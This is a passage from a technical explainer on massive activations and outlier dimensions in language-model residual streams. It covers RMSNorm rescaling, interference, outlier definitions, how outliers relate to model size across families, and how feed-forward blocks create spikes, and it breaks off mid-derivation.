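# Large and outlier features in the residual stream of language models: local effects and interference

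## What are large features in the residual stream, and what does "scaling" mean here?

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and revises that list in many steps before it predicts the next token. Most of the numbers have similar, modest magnitudes, but a few are far larger. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) reports that in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, the median magnitude is about 0.2 and the largest is 2,622. It also reports such values in a wide range of models.

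Engineers who run models in low-precision arithmetic care about these values because one huge number stretches the range that the format has to cover. Interpretability researchers want to know whether a number ten thousand times larger than its neighbours interferes with them.

### The residual stream and the pre-norm block

A language model keeps a vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At the start it holds only the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word or word piece. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. A block "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes"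 to it by adding its output. The stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier blocks have written, and it does no processing itself.

Most current models normalise what a block reads but not what it writes. Researchers call this design pre-norm. In the notation of Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, block $i$ updates the stream $h$ as follows:

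$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $F_i$ is the attention or feed-forward computation (attention also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens). The normalisation applies only to the copy that enters $F_i$. The block adds its output to the stream at full size, and nothing rescales the stream afterwards. If an early block adds 2,000 to an entry, the 2,000 stays there until a later block adds something close to −2,000.

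RMSNorm comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides each entry by the root-mean-square size of the whole vector and multiplies the result by a learned gain $g_j$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}$$

where $d$ is the width. Working code usually adds a small constant under the root for numerical stability, as in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026). The gain often drops out of the theory, because the weight matrix that comes next can absorb it. The formula then becomes $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, and the output always has length $\sqrt{d}$. The older LayerNorm, from which RMSNorm descends, also subtracts the mean of the entries first. Zhang and Sennrich dropped that step and found that models trained about as well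 without it.

Under this formula, one very large entry shrinks all the others in the normalized output. For a vector of 4,096 entries, all of size 1, the root-mean-square size is 1, and RMSNorm without the gain leaves the vector unchanged. If one entry rises to 2,000, the root-mean-square size becomes about 31.3. The large entry then comes out at about 64, which is the most that any entry of a vector this wide can reach, and the other 4,095 come out at about 0.03. Their values in the stream have not changed, but the next block receives them at about a thirtieth of their former size.

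### Coordinates, directions and features

A coordinate is one entry of the vector. A direction is any unit vector in the same space, which may combine thousands of coordinates. Reading the stream along a direction means taking its dot product with that direction. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French, and researchers usually treat each feature as a direction.

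The literature on large values uses the word "feature" differently. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as a single coordinate of the hidden state, so its "outlier features" are coordinates, whatever they represent. "Outlier dimension" is the safer term. Elhage and colleagues point out that, ignoring normalisation, rotating the residual stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. On that argument no coordinate is special, so the concentration of large values on single coordinates needs its own explanation.

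A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent many more features than that by using directions that are almost at right angles. Models have good reason to do this, because many neurons share the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks. It describes superposition itself as likely to carry over to real models, but the detailed geometry as much more uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis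 rather than an established fact. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this doesn't prove superposition, because it can happen even in a network with no more features than neurons.

Interference is the price of superposition. Suppose that the stream contains feature $u$ with strength $a$ and feature $v$ with strength $b$. A block that reads along $u$ gets

$$a + b\,(u \cdot v)$$

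and the second term is unwanted unless the two directions are exactly at right angles. With a cosine of 0.05 between them and both strengths at 1, the error is 5 percent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), another review, explains why a model might accept errors like that: if features are rarely active at the same time and non-linear steps filter out small noise, the extra features are worth more than the errors cost. In the toy networks that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes, training pushes feature directions apart, which keeps the errors down.

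That trade-off works less well when values are large. If $b$ is 2,000 and the cosine is still 0.05, the block reads 101 where it should read 1. Normalisation does not help, since it divides both terms by the same number. The model can avoid this problem only if the directions that later blocks read are nearly orthogonal to the large one, or if those blocks use the extra term. In the second case the extra term is not interference, which includes only effects that the computation does not require. (Some of these unrequired effects are helpful, and researchers call them constructive interference.) Interference is harder to measure than this definition suggests, and there are several competing measures.

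### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and growth with depth

Papers often run together three ways in which a residual stream can contain large numbers.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is unusually large across many tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. They found that these values were up to 20 times as large as those in other coordinates.

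Massive activations are rarer and much bigger. Each is a single number at one coordinate of one token. In LLaMA2-7B they occur only at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. A short sentence produces roughly 40,000 values in a layer, and at most four of them are massive activations. They also barely depend on the input. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call a token that holds massive activations a spike token.

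The overall length of the residual vector tends to grow from layer to layer because each block adds to it, without any one coordinate being responsible. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner described this growth as exponential in a 2023 post. Mingjie Sun and colleagues cite the post for the observation that the first token's vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, grows much faster than the rest. An average over all tokens can therefore mix general growth with massive activations. Comparing layers helps to tell them apart, because general growth continues with depth, while the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B appear in the output of layer 2, after a single layer of computation, and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

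Uniform growth of the whole vector also has a milder effect. Zhang and Sennrich show that RMSNorm gives the same output if every entry of its input doubles, so a block receives the same normalized input as before. However, a later block has to write a larger update to shift the stream by the same proportion.

Whether outlier dimensions and massive activations share coordinates seems to depend on the model. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations. But *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap in Qwen3-235B, where coordinates 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 at the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also consistently large at most other tokens. In the related Qwen3-Next, the same paper reports an outlier dimension but no massive activations, with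 no value in the stream above 38.5. Telling the two apart therefore requires looking at the pattern across tokens, not just at which coordinates are large. But the abstract of *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces massive activations as exceptionally large magnitudes in a few channels, which would describe an outlier dimension equally well.

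### How papers decide what counts as large

Three criteria are in common use, and they can give different verdicts on the same model.

The oldest definition comes from Dettmers and colleagues, who wanted to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic. *LLM.int8()* counts a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reaches 6.0 in at least 25 percent of layers and at least 6 percent of sequence positions. They chose these thresholds for practical reasons. The 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once the method processed every value of magnitude 6 or more separately in higher precision, and they set the other two thresholds so that the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier.

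Later papers do not always report Dettmers and colleagues' thresholds correctly. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a "6σ rule", meaning six standard deviations, on the OPT and BLOOM models. The threshold is an absolute 6.0, and the outlier analysis used four GPT-2 models, five models trained with Meta's Fairseq software and GPT-J. Mingjie Sun and colleagues give the three thresholds correctly but add a condition that a coordinate must pass on more than 90 of 100 sequences. Dettmers and colleagues also looked at the attention projections and the first feed-forward layer, and in a pre-norm model most of those multiplications receive values that are already normalised. A 6.0 there is probably not equivalent to a 6.0 in the raw stream.

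Mingjie Sun and colleagues proposed the second criterion, which applies to single values. It defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and "at least or around" 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. The definition is loose, as they acknowledge. In their LLaMA2-7B example, they do not count the fifth-largest value, 156.9, although it is nearly 800 times the median.

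The third criterion has no threshold. Chen and colleagues simply record the largest absolute value that occurs anywhere in the model over a fixed set of texts:

$$M = \max |a|$$

This is the number that matters most directly for low-precision arithmetic, because the range of a simple number format has to be wide enough to include it. It does not show how many values are large or how they compare with their neighbours.

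Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model in the survey by Chen and colleagues, shows how the last two criteria can diverge. Its $M$ is 7,968, about three times the peak of LLaMA2-7B. The median magnitude within the token that holds this peak is 13.9. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{7{,}968}{13.9} \approx 573$$

which is well short of 1,000, and Chen and colleagues record the model as having no massive activations. Qwen3-30B-A3B passes with a peak of only 1,512, because the median at its peak token is 0.578 and the ratio comes to about 2,600.

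Whether Qwen2.5-1.5B passes depends on which median is used, however. Chen and colleagues use the median of the peak token's own vector, while the 2024 definition uses the median of the hidden state, meaning all values for all tokens in a layer. The survey also reports that the cut-off for the top 10 percent of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 1.37. The peak token's median is above that, and a median can't exceed the top-10-percent cut-off of the same values, so the 1.37 must describe a wider set, most likely the whole layer. If so, the layer's median is at most 1.37, the ratio is at least 5,800, and the model easily passes under the original wording. A spike token can have a value far larger than those in the rest of the text and still fail the per-token test if its other entries are raised too.

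### Size scaling and rescaling

"Scaling" has two meanings in this literature. When Dettmers and colleagues write that outliers emerge "as we scale transformers", they mean growth in the model. Size scaling is the change in some property as parameters, width or training data increase. When Qiu and colleagues write that outliers "rescale" the other components, they mean the division inside RMSNorm, as in the calculation above where one entry of 2,000 reduced all the others to a thirtieth. Rescaling happens inside a single model, at every block, each time it processes a token. (Papers on low-precision arithmetic add one more usage, the "scaling constant" that maps values onto the available integers. "Quantisation scale" is a clearer name for it.)

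The two can be connected, but neither implies the other. If a larger model has a peak ten times higher and its other values stay the same, rescaling shrinks those values about ten times more. If everything in the larger model grows tenfold, RMSNorm cancels the growth and the blocks receive the same input as before. A chart of $M$ against parameter count does not show which case applies.

### Local in what sense?

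The effect of a large value can be local in four ways, and the architecture treats each one differently.

A large feature's effect can stay at its own coordinate. RMSNorm tends to spread it to the others, because it divides by a number that depends on every coordinate. Qiu and colleagues contrast RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, a replacement that squashes each coordinate separately, so one coordinate doesn't directly affect another. The effect can also stay at its own token. Normalisation and feed-forward blocks handle each token separately, so only attention can carry the effect to other tokens. Across layers, the effect persists by default, because whatever a block adds remains in the stream until a later block cancels it. Finally, an effect may reach some attention heads and miss others. Heads are parallel units within an attention block, each with its own matrices and often working in only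 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream and never interact.

Some papers use "local" and "global" more loosely. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call massive activations global because they persist across layers, although a massive activation occupies very few coordinates and tokens. Attention sinks are tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever their meaning. Sun and colleagues call them local because they push individual heads towards nearby words, although a sink affects tokens all along the text.

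A value's location is also a poor guide to how far its effect reaches. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B occupy two coordinates at two tokens. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues set those four numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69 percent to 37 percent, so something far from those four positions depended on them. The main question is how far such effects extend along each of the four lines, and whether the computation they reach uses them or is only disrupted by them.

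## Do outlier features appear as models get larger?

Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that outlier dimensions spread suddenly to every layer of a transformer at about 6.7 billion parameters. The claim drew attention because the usual methods of 8-bit arithmetic began to fail at about the same size. Later work partly supports it, since large values tend to grow with size among models that share a family and a training recipe. But models with well under a billion parameters also have outliers, and a 52-billion-parameter model with different training settings shows none of the 8-bit damage. A model's family now matters far more than its parameter count.

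### The jump near 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues examined ten models: the GPT-2 series, Meta's Fairseq series, and EleutherAI's GPT-J. For each model, they counted the coordinates that passed their three thresholds (6.0 in magnitude, 25 percent of layers, 6 percent of token positions). They also recorded each model's perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column gives the median value of the most common outlier, without its sign.

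| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier coordinates | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
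| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

Outliers go from about 60 percent of layers in the 6.0B row (GPT-J) to all layers in the 6.7B row, a jump that Dettmers and colleagues call a phase shift. The 6.7B model has only 12 percent more parameters than GPT-J, but the two come from different organisations, which trained them with different software. The Fairseq series alone has no model between 2.7B and 6.7B, so it shows only that the change happened somewhere in that 2.5-fold range.

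The Fairseq series is also uneven below the jump. Outliers affect more layers and more tokens at 1.3B than at 2.7B, and the median outlier shrinks from 23 to 16 between 125M and 2.7B before it rises to 40. Each size was trained only once, so the table cannot show how much of this unevenness is due to chance.

### The same data against perplexity

When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the share of affected layers against perplexity, the curve looked smooth, so they concluded that outliers do not emerge suddenly. They consider model size only one of several factors that lead to outliers, along with the amount and quality of training data.

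The number of outlier coordinates fits this account well. It never drops when the models are sorted by falling perplexity: 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7. When they are sorted by size, it drops once, from four in the 1.3B Fairseq model to two in the 1.5B GPT-2. The Fairseq model has the lower perplexity of the two, so sorting by perplexity removes this drop.

The evidence that outlier features spread smoothly across layers is weaker. GPT-J and the 6.7B model are also next to each other on the perplexity axis, at 13.8 and 13.3, so the share of layers affected still jumps from 62 to 100 percent between them. The smooth line in the plot is a spline that interpolates between a handful of points.

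### What zeroing the outliers did

To test whether the models use these coordinates, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero just before the hidden state entered the attention projections. The share of attention going to the most-attended token fell from about 40 percent to about 20 percent. They measured this one layer at a time and passed the unaltered attention on to the next layer, so that errors could not build up. When they let the change run through the whole model, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 percent. Zeroing seven random coordinates instead lowered attention to the top token by at most 0.3 percent and raised perplexity by 0.1 percent.

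Zeroing random coordinates is a weaker control than the contrast suggests, because ordinary coordinates mostly stay between −3.5 and 3.5, and zeroing one of them changes the vector far less than zeroing one that holds 40 or 60. The experiment shows that the models depend heavily on a handful of coordinates, but not how much of the damage comes simply from the size of the change.

This dependence also appears below 6.7 billion parameters. In the smallest GPT-2, zeroing the one outlier coordinate cut attention to the top token from 45 to 19 percent, a drop of 26 percentage points. The drop in the 6.7B model was 22 points, from 35 to 13 percent.

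### How a threshold can make gradual growth look sudden

Some of the suddenness comes from counting the layers whose values exceed a fixed threshold of 6.0. Suppose that the values at one coordinate are spread evenly between 3 and 6 across the layers of a model. No layer exceeds the threshold, so the model has no outlier there. In a larger model where every value is 1.5 times as big, the values run from 4.5 to 9, and two thirds of the layers exceed it. When the values are twice as big as in the first model, all of the layers do. The values have only doubled, but the share of affected layers has risen from zero to 100 percent, and further growth in the values can't raise it.

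The requirement that a coordinate pass in a quarter of layers adds to this effect. Dettmers gives more detail in a blog post that he calls a more speculative version of the paper. On his account, outliers are already present in the attention projections at 125 million parameters. Between 350 million and 1.3 billion, they also appear in the feed-forward layers, but their coordinates still vary between layers and between batches of text. At 2.7 to 6 billion, about 60 percent of layers use the same coordinate, and at 6.7 billion all of them do. If so, part of what grows with size is the share of layers that use the same coordinate, and large values scattered over many coordinates would not count as outliers under this requirement until enough layers shared one.

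The cut-offs for layers and tokens were set from the outlier in the smallest model, the 117M GPT-2. That outlier meets both exactly, at 25 percent of layers and 6 percent of tokens. The table would therefore also show a zero for a model whose outlier affected slightly fewer layers or tokens.

Counting cannot explain the whole change, because the outliers also grow in magnitude. The median outlier in the Fairseq series rose from 16 at 2.7B parameters to 40 at 6.7B and 58 at 13B. The growth seems to slow down afterwards. Dettmers puts the outliers of OPT-66B, a later Meta model, at about 95, roughly 1.6 times the 13B figure for five times the parameters. He takes this as a sign that the rapid growth is temporary.

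### Outliers in much smaller models

Researchers had found outliers in small models a year before the 6.7-billion claim. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) covers BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and several of its relatives. BERT normalises the vector after each block adds its output, so a layer's final step multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for coordinates where both the gain and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. The 12-layer BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. In a brief experiment, up to 95 percent of the tokens in a Wikipedia corpus had abnormally large values at these coordinates.

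They then set the gain and bias of the outlier coordinates to zero in every layer. In BERT-base, this changed 48 numbers and raised the model's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Changing 48 random numbers of the same kind raised it to 2.31. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, zeroing the outlier coordinates raised perplexity about ninefold, within the range Dettmers and colleagues reported for zeroing outliers in their models. The comparison is rough, since BERT predicts masked words and the two interventions differ. In RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85.

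The four standard BERT sizes also form a small size series, although Kovaleva and colleagues do not present them that way. Zeroing all the outliers raised the loss by 0.67 in BERT-small, 1.21 in BERT-medium, 2.23 in BERT-base and 3.21 in BERT-large. Dependence on the outliers therefore grows steadily with size, with no sign of a critical size. The increase from BERT-base to BERT-large is partly an artefact, because BERT-large has three outlier coordinates where the others have two, and Kovaleva and colleagues loosened their rule to find those three.

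BERT's dependence on these coordinates is also reversible. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both coordinates after fine-tuning BERT-base on the GLUE language tasks, the score on one task fell by 44.1 points. When they disabled the coordinates before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 2.9 points, so the model had learned to work without them. Two public copies of BERT-base have their outliers at different coordinates, which suggests that the particular coordinate is arbitrary. GPT-2 and three other transformers showed a similar effect.

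Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, found the same outliers while studying how to run transformers at lower numerical precision. Converting BERT's weights and activations to 8 bits cut its average GLUE score from 83.06 to 71.03, while converting the weights alone did no harm. They then kept the weights in full precision and converted only the activations, leaving out one part of the network at a time. Leaving out the residual sum after the feed-forward block gave by far the largest recovery. With all the other activations in 8 bits, it raised the score on one task, MNLI, from 42.67 to 82.56, close to the original 84.91. A few coordinates caused the problem across many texts, and their large values tended to fall on a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Bondarenko and colleagues found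 a similar problem in BERT-large, RoBERTa and two compact models, so 8-bit conversion can also fail in models with far fewer than billions of parameters.

Massive activations, extreme values that occur at only a few tokens, do not require a large model. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found dominant activations in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, in image classifiers and in a GPT they trained on Shakespeare. Zeroing the top four activations in the Shakespeare model cut its accuracy from 63.5 to 26.0 percent, while zeroing four random ones made almost no difference. In Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, zeroing the top six cut accuracy from 41.2 to 21.1 percent. These activations are large relative to the rest of their own networks, so the result is more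 about dominance within a vector than absolute size.

### Large models with other training settings

If scale alone produced outliers, every large model would have them. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested this idea by training 17 models from scratch at the AI company Cohere. They measured the average change in accuracy across eight tasks after a simple conversion to 8 bits. They began with models of 410 million parameters, where the conversion barely affected accuracy whatever the settings. They then moved to 6 billion parameters, kept the architecture fixed and changed one or two settings at a time.

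Four choices mattered:

- **Number format.** With otherwise identical settings, a model trained in fp16 lost 0.76 percent and one trained in bf16 gained 0.32 percent. Both are 16-bit formats, but bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes.
- **Gradient clipping**, which caps the size of the gradient at each training step. With weak weight decay, a model without clipping lost 1.36 percent and one with clipping gained 0.41 percent.
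- **Weight decay**, which pulls weights towards zero. Without clipping, the loss was 0.09 percent at a decay of 0.1 and 1.36 percent at 0.001. With bf16 and clipping in place, a weaker decay of 0.01 did no harm.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random neurons during training. Rates of 0 and 0.1 were harmless, while 0.4 and 0.8 cost 0.27 and 0.57 percent.

The type of position encoding made no notable difference. Ahmadian and colleagues then combined the best settings (bf16, clipping, a decay of 0.1 and no dropout) and trained models of up to 52 billion parameters for more than 200,000 steps. Their paper reports the 52B result inconsistently, as a drop of both 0.24 percent and 0.26 percent in the introduction and a gain of 0.08 percent in the results section. All three changes are far smaller than the 42 percent drop they cite for OPT-66B under the same kind of conversion.

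This is good evidence that a large model can avoid the 8-bit failure, but weaker evidence about what causes it. Even the worst 6B variant lost only 1.73 percent, so none of the controlled runs reproduced a collapse like OPT's. Ahmadian and colleagues did not train a 13B or 52B model with the bad settings, which would have been very expensive. OPT also differs from their models in data and hardware as well as number format.

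The link to outliers is even less direct. In the variants they examined, no coordinate qualified as an outlier under the full three-part rule because the 6.0 threshold was too high. This counts against the idea that such outliers appear as models get larger. The researchers also tried several adaptations of the criterion, but none of the resulting measures clearly tracked how much a model degraded in 8 bits. The 6 percent condition would also miss massive activations. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a coordinate has to be large at about 123 of them to count, and massive activations often occur at only one or two. Their models could therefore contain massive activations and still have no outliers by this test.

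### Peaks in recent open models

Chen and colleagues surveyed massive activations in May 2026. They ran 5,000 texts, averaging about 3,900 tokens, through 24 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from eight model families and recorded the largest absolute activation anywhere in each checkpoint. This maximum was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24. They also applied their per-token version of the 1,000-fold test from Mingjie Sun and colleagues, which they call the Sun criterion.

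By the survey's count, 20 of the 24 models pass. The four that fail are Qwen2.5-1.5B and three models from Qwen3.5, an Alibaba family with unusually small peaks. The count may be slightly too high, because the values in the survey's table fall short for two of the models that pass. Gemma-2-2B has a peak of 2,992 and a median of 50.5, a ratio of about 59, and Qwen3.5-27B has a ratio of about 740. The table may list a different position from the one that passed.

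That table also requires care because, for most models, it gives the largest values in one representative layer, which can be well below the global maximum. It lists 22,144 for Qwen2.5-32B, whose global maximum is 30,848, and 167 for Qwen3.5-27B, whose global maximum is about 1,850 (calculated from a ratio given elsewhere in the survey). Qwen3.5's global maximum rises with model size throughout, but its single-layer values rise from 122 at 0.8B to 956 at 9B and then fall to 167 at 27B.

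The values below are global maxima except where an asterisk marks a single-layer value, which the global maximum must at least equal.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7,968 (1.5B) | 13,248 (7B) | 30,848 (32B) |
| Qwen3, without experts | 14,208* (1.7B) | 17,664* (8B) | 35,328 (32B) |
| Qwen3.5, without experts | 122 (0.8B) | 956 (9B) | about 1,850 (27B) |
| Gemma 2 | 2,992* (2B) | 1,656* (9B) | 157,696* (27B) |
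| Gemma 3 | 245,760* (4B) | – | 696,320 (27B) |

Peaks rise with model size in every row except Gemma 2, where Chen and colleagues confirm that the 9B model's global maximum is below the 2B model's. Peaks differ much more between rows than within them. Gemma-3-27B's peak of 696,320 is nearly four orders of magnitude above the lowest in the survey. Size explains little of this difference, since Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same nominal size but their peaks differ by a factor of nearly 400.

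Peaks do not change in a consistent direction across model generations either. They rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then collapsed in Qwen3.5, while they rose sharply from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Only the Gemma 3 checkpoints had been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), so the Gemma comparison does not isolate the effect of generation. In Qwen2.5, however, instruction tuning left the peak unchanged at 1.5B, raised it by half a percent at 7B and lowered it from 30,848 to 22,144 at 32B. These results do not suggest that tuning could account for the rise in Gemma 3.

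### Experts and training length

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Chen and colleagues compared two such models with ordinary (dense) models of similar total size. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaks at 1,512, which is 23.4 times lower than Qwen3-32B's peak of 35,328. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B peaks at 132, which is 14.0 times lower than Qwen3.5-27B's peak.

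The expert models may have low peaks because they use only about 3 billion parameters per token (hence "A3B") and so behave like small models. This could be true in Qwen3.5, where the expert model's peak of 132 is close to the dense 0.8B model's 122. It doesn't explain the Qwen3 result, because even the dense 1.7B model peaks at 14,208 or more. Not all mixture-of-experts models have low peaks, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reaches at least 43,008, more than any dense Qwen model in the survey.

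Peaks are slightly higher after longer training. Four checkpoints of Ling-mini, a model from Ant Group, peak at 7,648, 9,024, 9,600 and 10,240 after 5, 10, 15 and 20 trillion training tokens, a 1.34-fold rise overall. The last two increases are only 6 to 7 percent each and could partly be noise, because when Chen and colleagues rescanned four other models on random subsets of the texts, the peak of one varied by about 10 percent.

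Ling-mini's peak had already reached three quarters of its final size at the first checkpoint, consistent with the earlier finding by Kovaleva and colleagues that outliers begin to form early in training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, 2025) tracked how massive activations develop across many checkpoints of the Pythia models. A single formula with five adjustable parameters, combining a logarithm with an exponential, described the growth well at several model sizes. The study concludes that a model's design governs how its massive activations emerge.

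Chen and colleagues stress that all the comparisons in the survey are observational. They trained none of the models, and two checkpoints that differ in size or in their use of experts may also differ in data, learning rate or other unpublished choices. The expert comparison uses two pairs of models, and the training comparison uses one model.

They also ran a small 8-bit test on eight of the models to see whether the peaks matter in practice. At each model's peak layer, they rounded the activations to 8 bits, using a range wide enough to include the largest value, and compared the error with the signal. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had the lowest peak, had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.1 decibels, so the error had about a thousandth of the signal's power. Most models with medium or high peaks had ratios of only 10 to 14 decibels. But Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also had much lower ratios than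 the 0.8B model despite their low peaks, so the peak alone is a rough guide to the error.

### Which claims about size hold

Within a family, a larger model usually has a higher peak, but the peak grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. Qwen2.5-32B has 21 times the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B and about four times its peak. The number of outlier coordinates follows a similar pattern in the older models, and never falls with size within either the GPT-2 or the Fairseq family.

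Neither pattern carries over to other families. Gemma-3-4B has a peak about seven times that of Qwen3-32B, so parameter count cannot predict the peak of a model from an unfamiliar family. Nor is 6.7 billion parameters a general boundary, since BERT has influential outliers at a far smaller size and Cohere's 52B model does not show the 8-bit failure. Dettmers advised researchers not to generalise from transformers below 6.7 billion parameters to those above. That advice probably applies better to the Fairseq and OPT models than to transformers in general.

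Even within a family, a higher peak does not always mean that normalisation shrinks a token's other values more. The single-layer table allows this comparison because it gives the peak and the median of the same token. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B, the peak rises from 13,248 to 22,144 and the median from 5.00 to 8.62. Both grow about 1.7-fold, so RMSNorm cancels most of the difference, and the ordinary values are about as small relative to the peak in both models. From Gemma-3-4B to Gemma-3-27B, the peak rises 2.8-fold while the median falls from 86.5 to 31.2. The peak-to-median ratio rises from about 2,800 to about 22,000, so the ordinary values at that token reach the next block far smaller relative to the peak.

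## How does a transformer produce a massive activation?

In most transformers, a massive activation appears abruptly in an early layer, stays nearly constant through the middle of the network and disappears near the end. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, an ICML paper by Shangwen Sun and colleagues first posted as a preprint in March 2026, explains this pattern. According to the paper, a feed-forward block can turn a modest input into a value in the thousands if the input points in one particular direction, and the first token of a text nearly always points that way. Later work supports much of this account and shows that some newer models produce massive activations at several depths, each time just before a particular kind of layer.

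### Rise, plateau and fall

Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared what each block adds to the residual stream with what the stream contains afterwards. They found huge values in the outputs of one or a few early blocks, which they call step-up blocks, and again in the outputs of blocks near the end, which they call step-down blocks. The spikes therefore do not build up gradually from modest additions by every block. The pattern held in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 48 layers.

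The depth of the rise varies between models. In LLaMA2-7B, the spike lasts from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, place the rise at layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. (Some papers number layers from zero and others from one, so their figures can differ by one for the same layer.)

Between the rise and the fall, the residual sum carries the spike forward. When Fahradyan and colleagues removed the residual connections from their networks, massive activations still arose in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones. They also found that the large values in ResNet18, an image classifier, grow a little with each layer, with no clear starting point.

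Removing a spike is harder than keeping it, because a late block's input after RMSNorm barely depends on how large the spike is. In a vector of 4,096 entries where every entry except the spike is 1, RMSNorm turns a spike of 2,000 into 63.97 and a spike of 2,600 into 63.98. A step-down block will therefore subtract almost the same amount in both cases. Removal probably works only because a spike's size varies so little from text to text that subtracting a fixed amount removes most of it.

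Shi and colleagues report that massive activations appear again at the first token in the last two layers, but they don't explain why. This reappearance could be the same event as the fall, because the large opposite value that cancels a spike would look like a second spike in a plot of block outputs.

### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

Llama and Qwen models use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU. Let $x$ be the normalised vector that enters the block, with the learned gains of RMSNorm absorbed into the weights. Each neuron $i$ in the block has two weight vectors, $g_i$ (the gate) and $u_i$, and computes

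$$z_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

The block's output at coordinate $k$ is a weighted sum over the neurons, $y_k = \sum_i w_{ki} z_i$. SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for large negative inputs and returns large positive inputs almost unchanged. For spike tokens, Shangwen Sun and colleagues treat it as the identity, so that

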